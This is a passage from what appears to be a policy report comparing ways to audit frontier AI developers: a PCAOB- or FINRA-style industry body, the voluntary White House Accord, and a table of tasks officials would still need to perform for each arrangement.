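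Those seats may also be unnecessary. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let an ordinary regulator pay high salaries and charge the industry, but says Congress has never given a direct regulator all the advantages of a FINRA-style body. The PCAOB, which sets its own pay and collects fees, comes close, but it gives no seats to the firms it inspects. An AI body built like the PCAOB could hire the same engineers as a FINRA-style body and still invite companies to advise on technical rules.

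Nguyen and colleagues raise further problems that FINRA never faced. A body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be an extremely attractive target for spies. Its findings could also be dangerous, so they recommend deciding in advance which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified. Allied governments may not trust a body that American companies pay for, so they would reserve seats for those governments and for public interest groups.

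### Voluntary audits under the White House Accord

The White House Accord requires no new institution or legislation, which is its main advantage. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor then tests the controls and the monitoring, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems.

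ITPro reports that OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its agreements with four outside assessors. On 3 December the signatories promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against.

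National Law Review notes that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence and no testing methods. It does not require a company to publish the results and has no penalty for ignoring it, so Scholl's worries about choice, payment and weak penalties all apply. A company could hire an agreeable auditor, keep the report private and truthfully say that it had met its commitment.

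A defender of voluntary audits could reply that nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer, and that a law passed too soon might lock in bad methods. Voluntary audits let companies and evaluators find out what works, and the signatories acknowledge that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. That is a good reason to start with voluntary audits, but only if outsiders can learn from them. If the companies keep the terms, methods and failures private, lawmakers will know little more in a year than they do now.

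### What officials must still do themselves

Each arrangement leaves some of the work with the government. The table lists what officials would need to do for the audits to be reliable. In some cases, this is more than the current proposals require.

| Task | Public agency | Licensed auditors | Industry body | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Write it and apply it | Write it; auditors turn it into tests | Approve the body's rules and write any it fails to produce | Write one, since the companies otherwise set their own |
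| Judge auditors' competence | Test its own staff and contractors | Examine applicants and revoke licences | Examine the body's staff and veto unsuitable governors | Assess the chosen auditors, with no power to reject them |
| Detect a weak audit | Invite outside review | Grade samples again, plant faults and compare auditors | Inspect the body's examinations, especially of its largest members | Study whatever the companies disclose |
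| Repeat a test | Repeat its own doubtful results | Repeat disputed results and a random sample | Repeat tests when the body may have favoured a member | Test public products; ask permission for the rest |
| Act on a bad result | Order a fix or stop a release | Do the same, because auditors can only report | Suspend models and impose large fines | Rely on other laws |

Officials who require a model to be "safe" also need to define the term. If they leave auditors to decide what counts as substantial help with a nerve agent, a developer can comply by finding an auditor with a lenient definition.

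Officials are most likely to neglect repeating an auditor's tests, because doing so is expensive and usually confirms what the auditor found. To repeat a test, they also need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to access the same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order another assessment, but a licensed IVO would carry it out. If there are only three IVOs and they all use the same flawed method, the second assessment will repeat the mistake.

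A public agency also needs someone to check its work. Its testers may overlook a danger, or their superiors may not want to hear about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could repeat some of the agency's tests and report to Congress, if the law gave it the same access to unreleased models.
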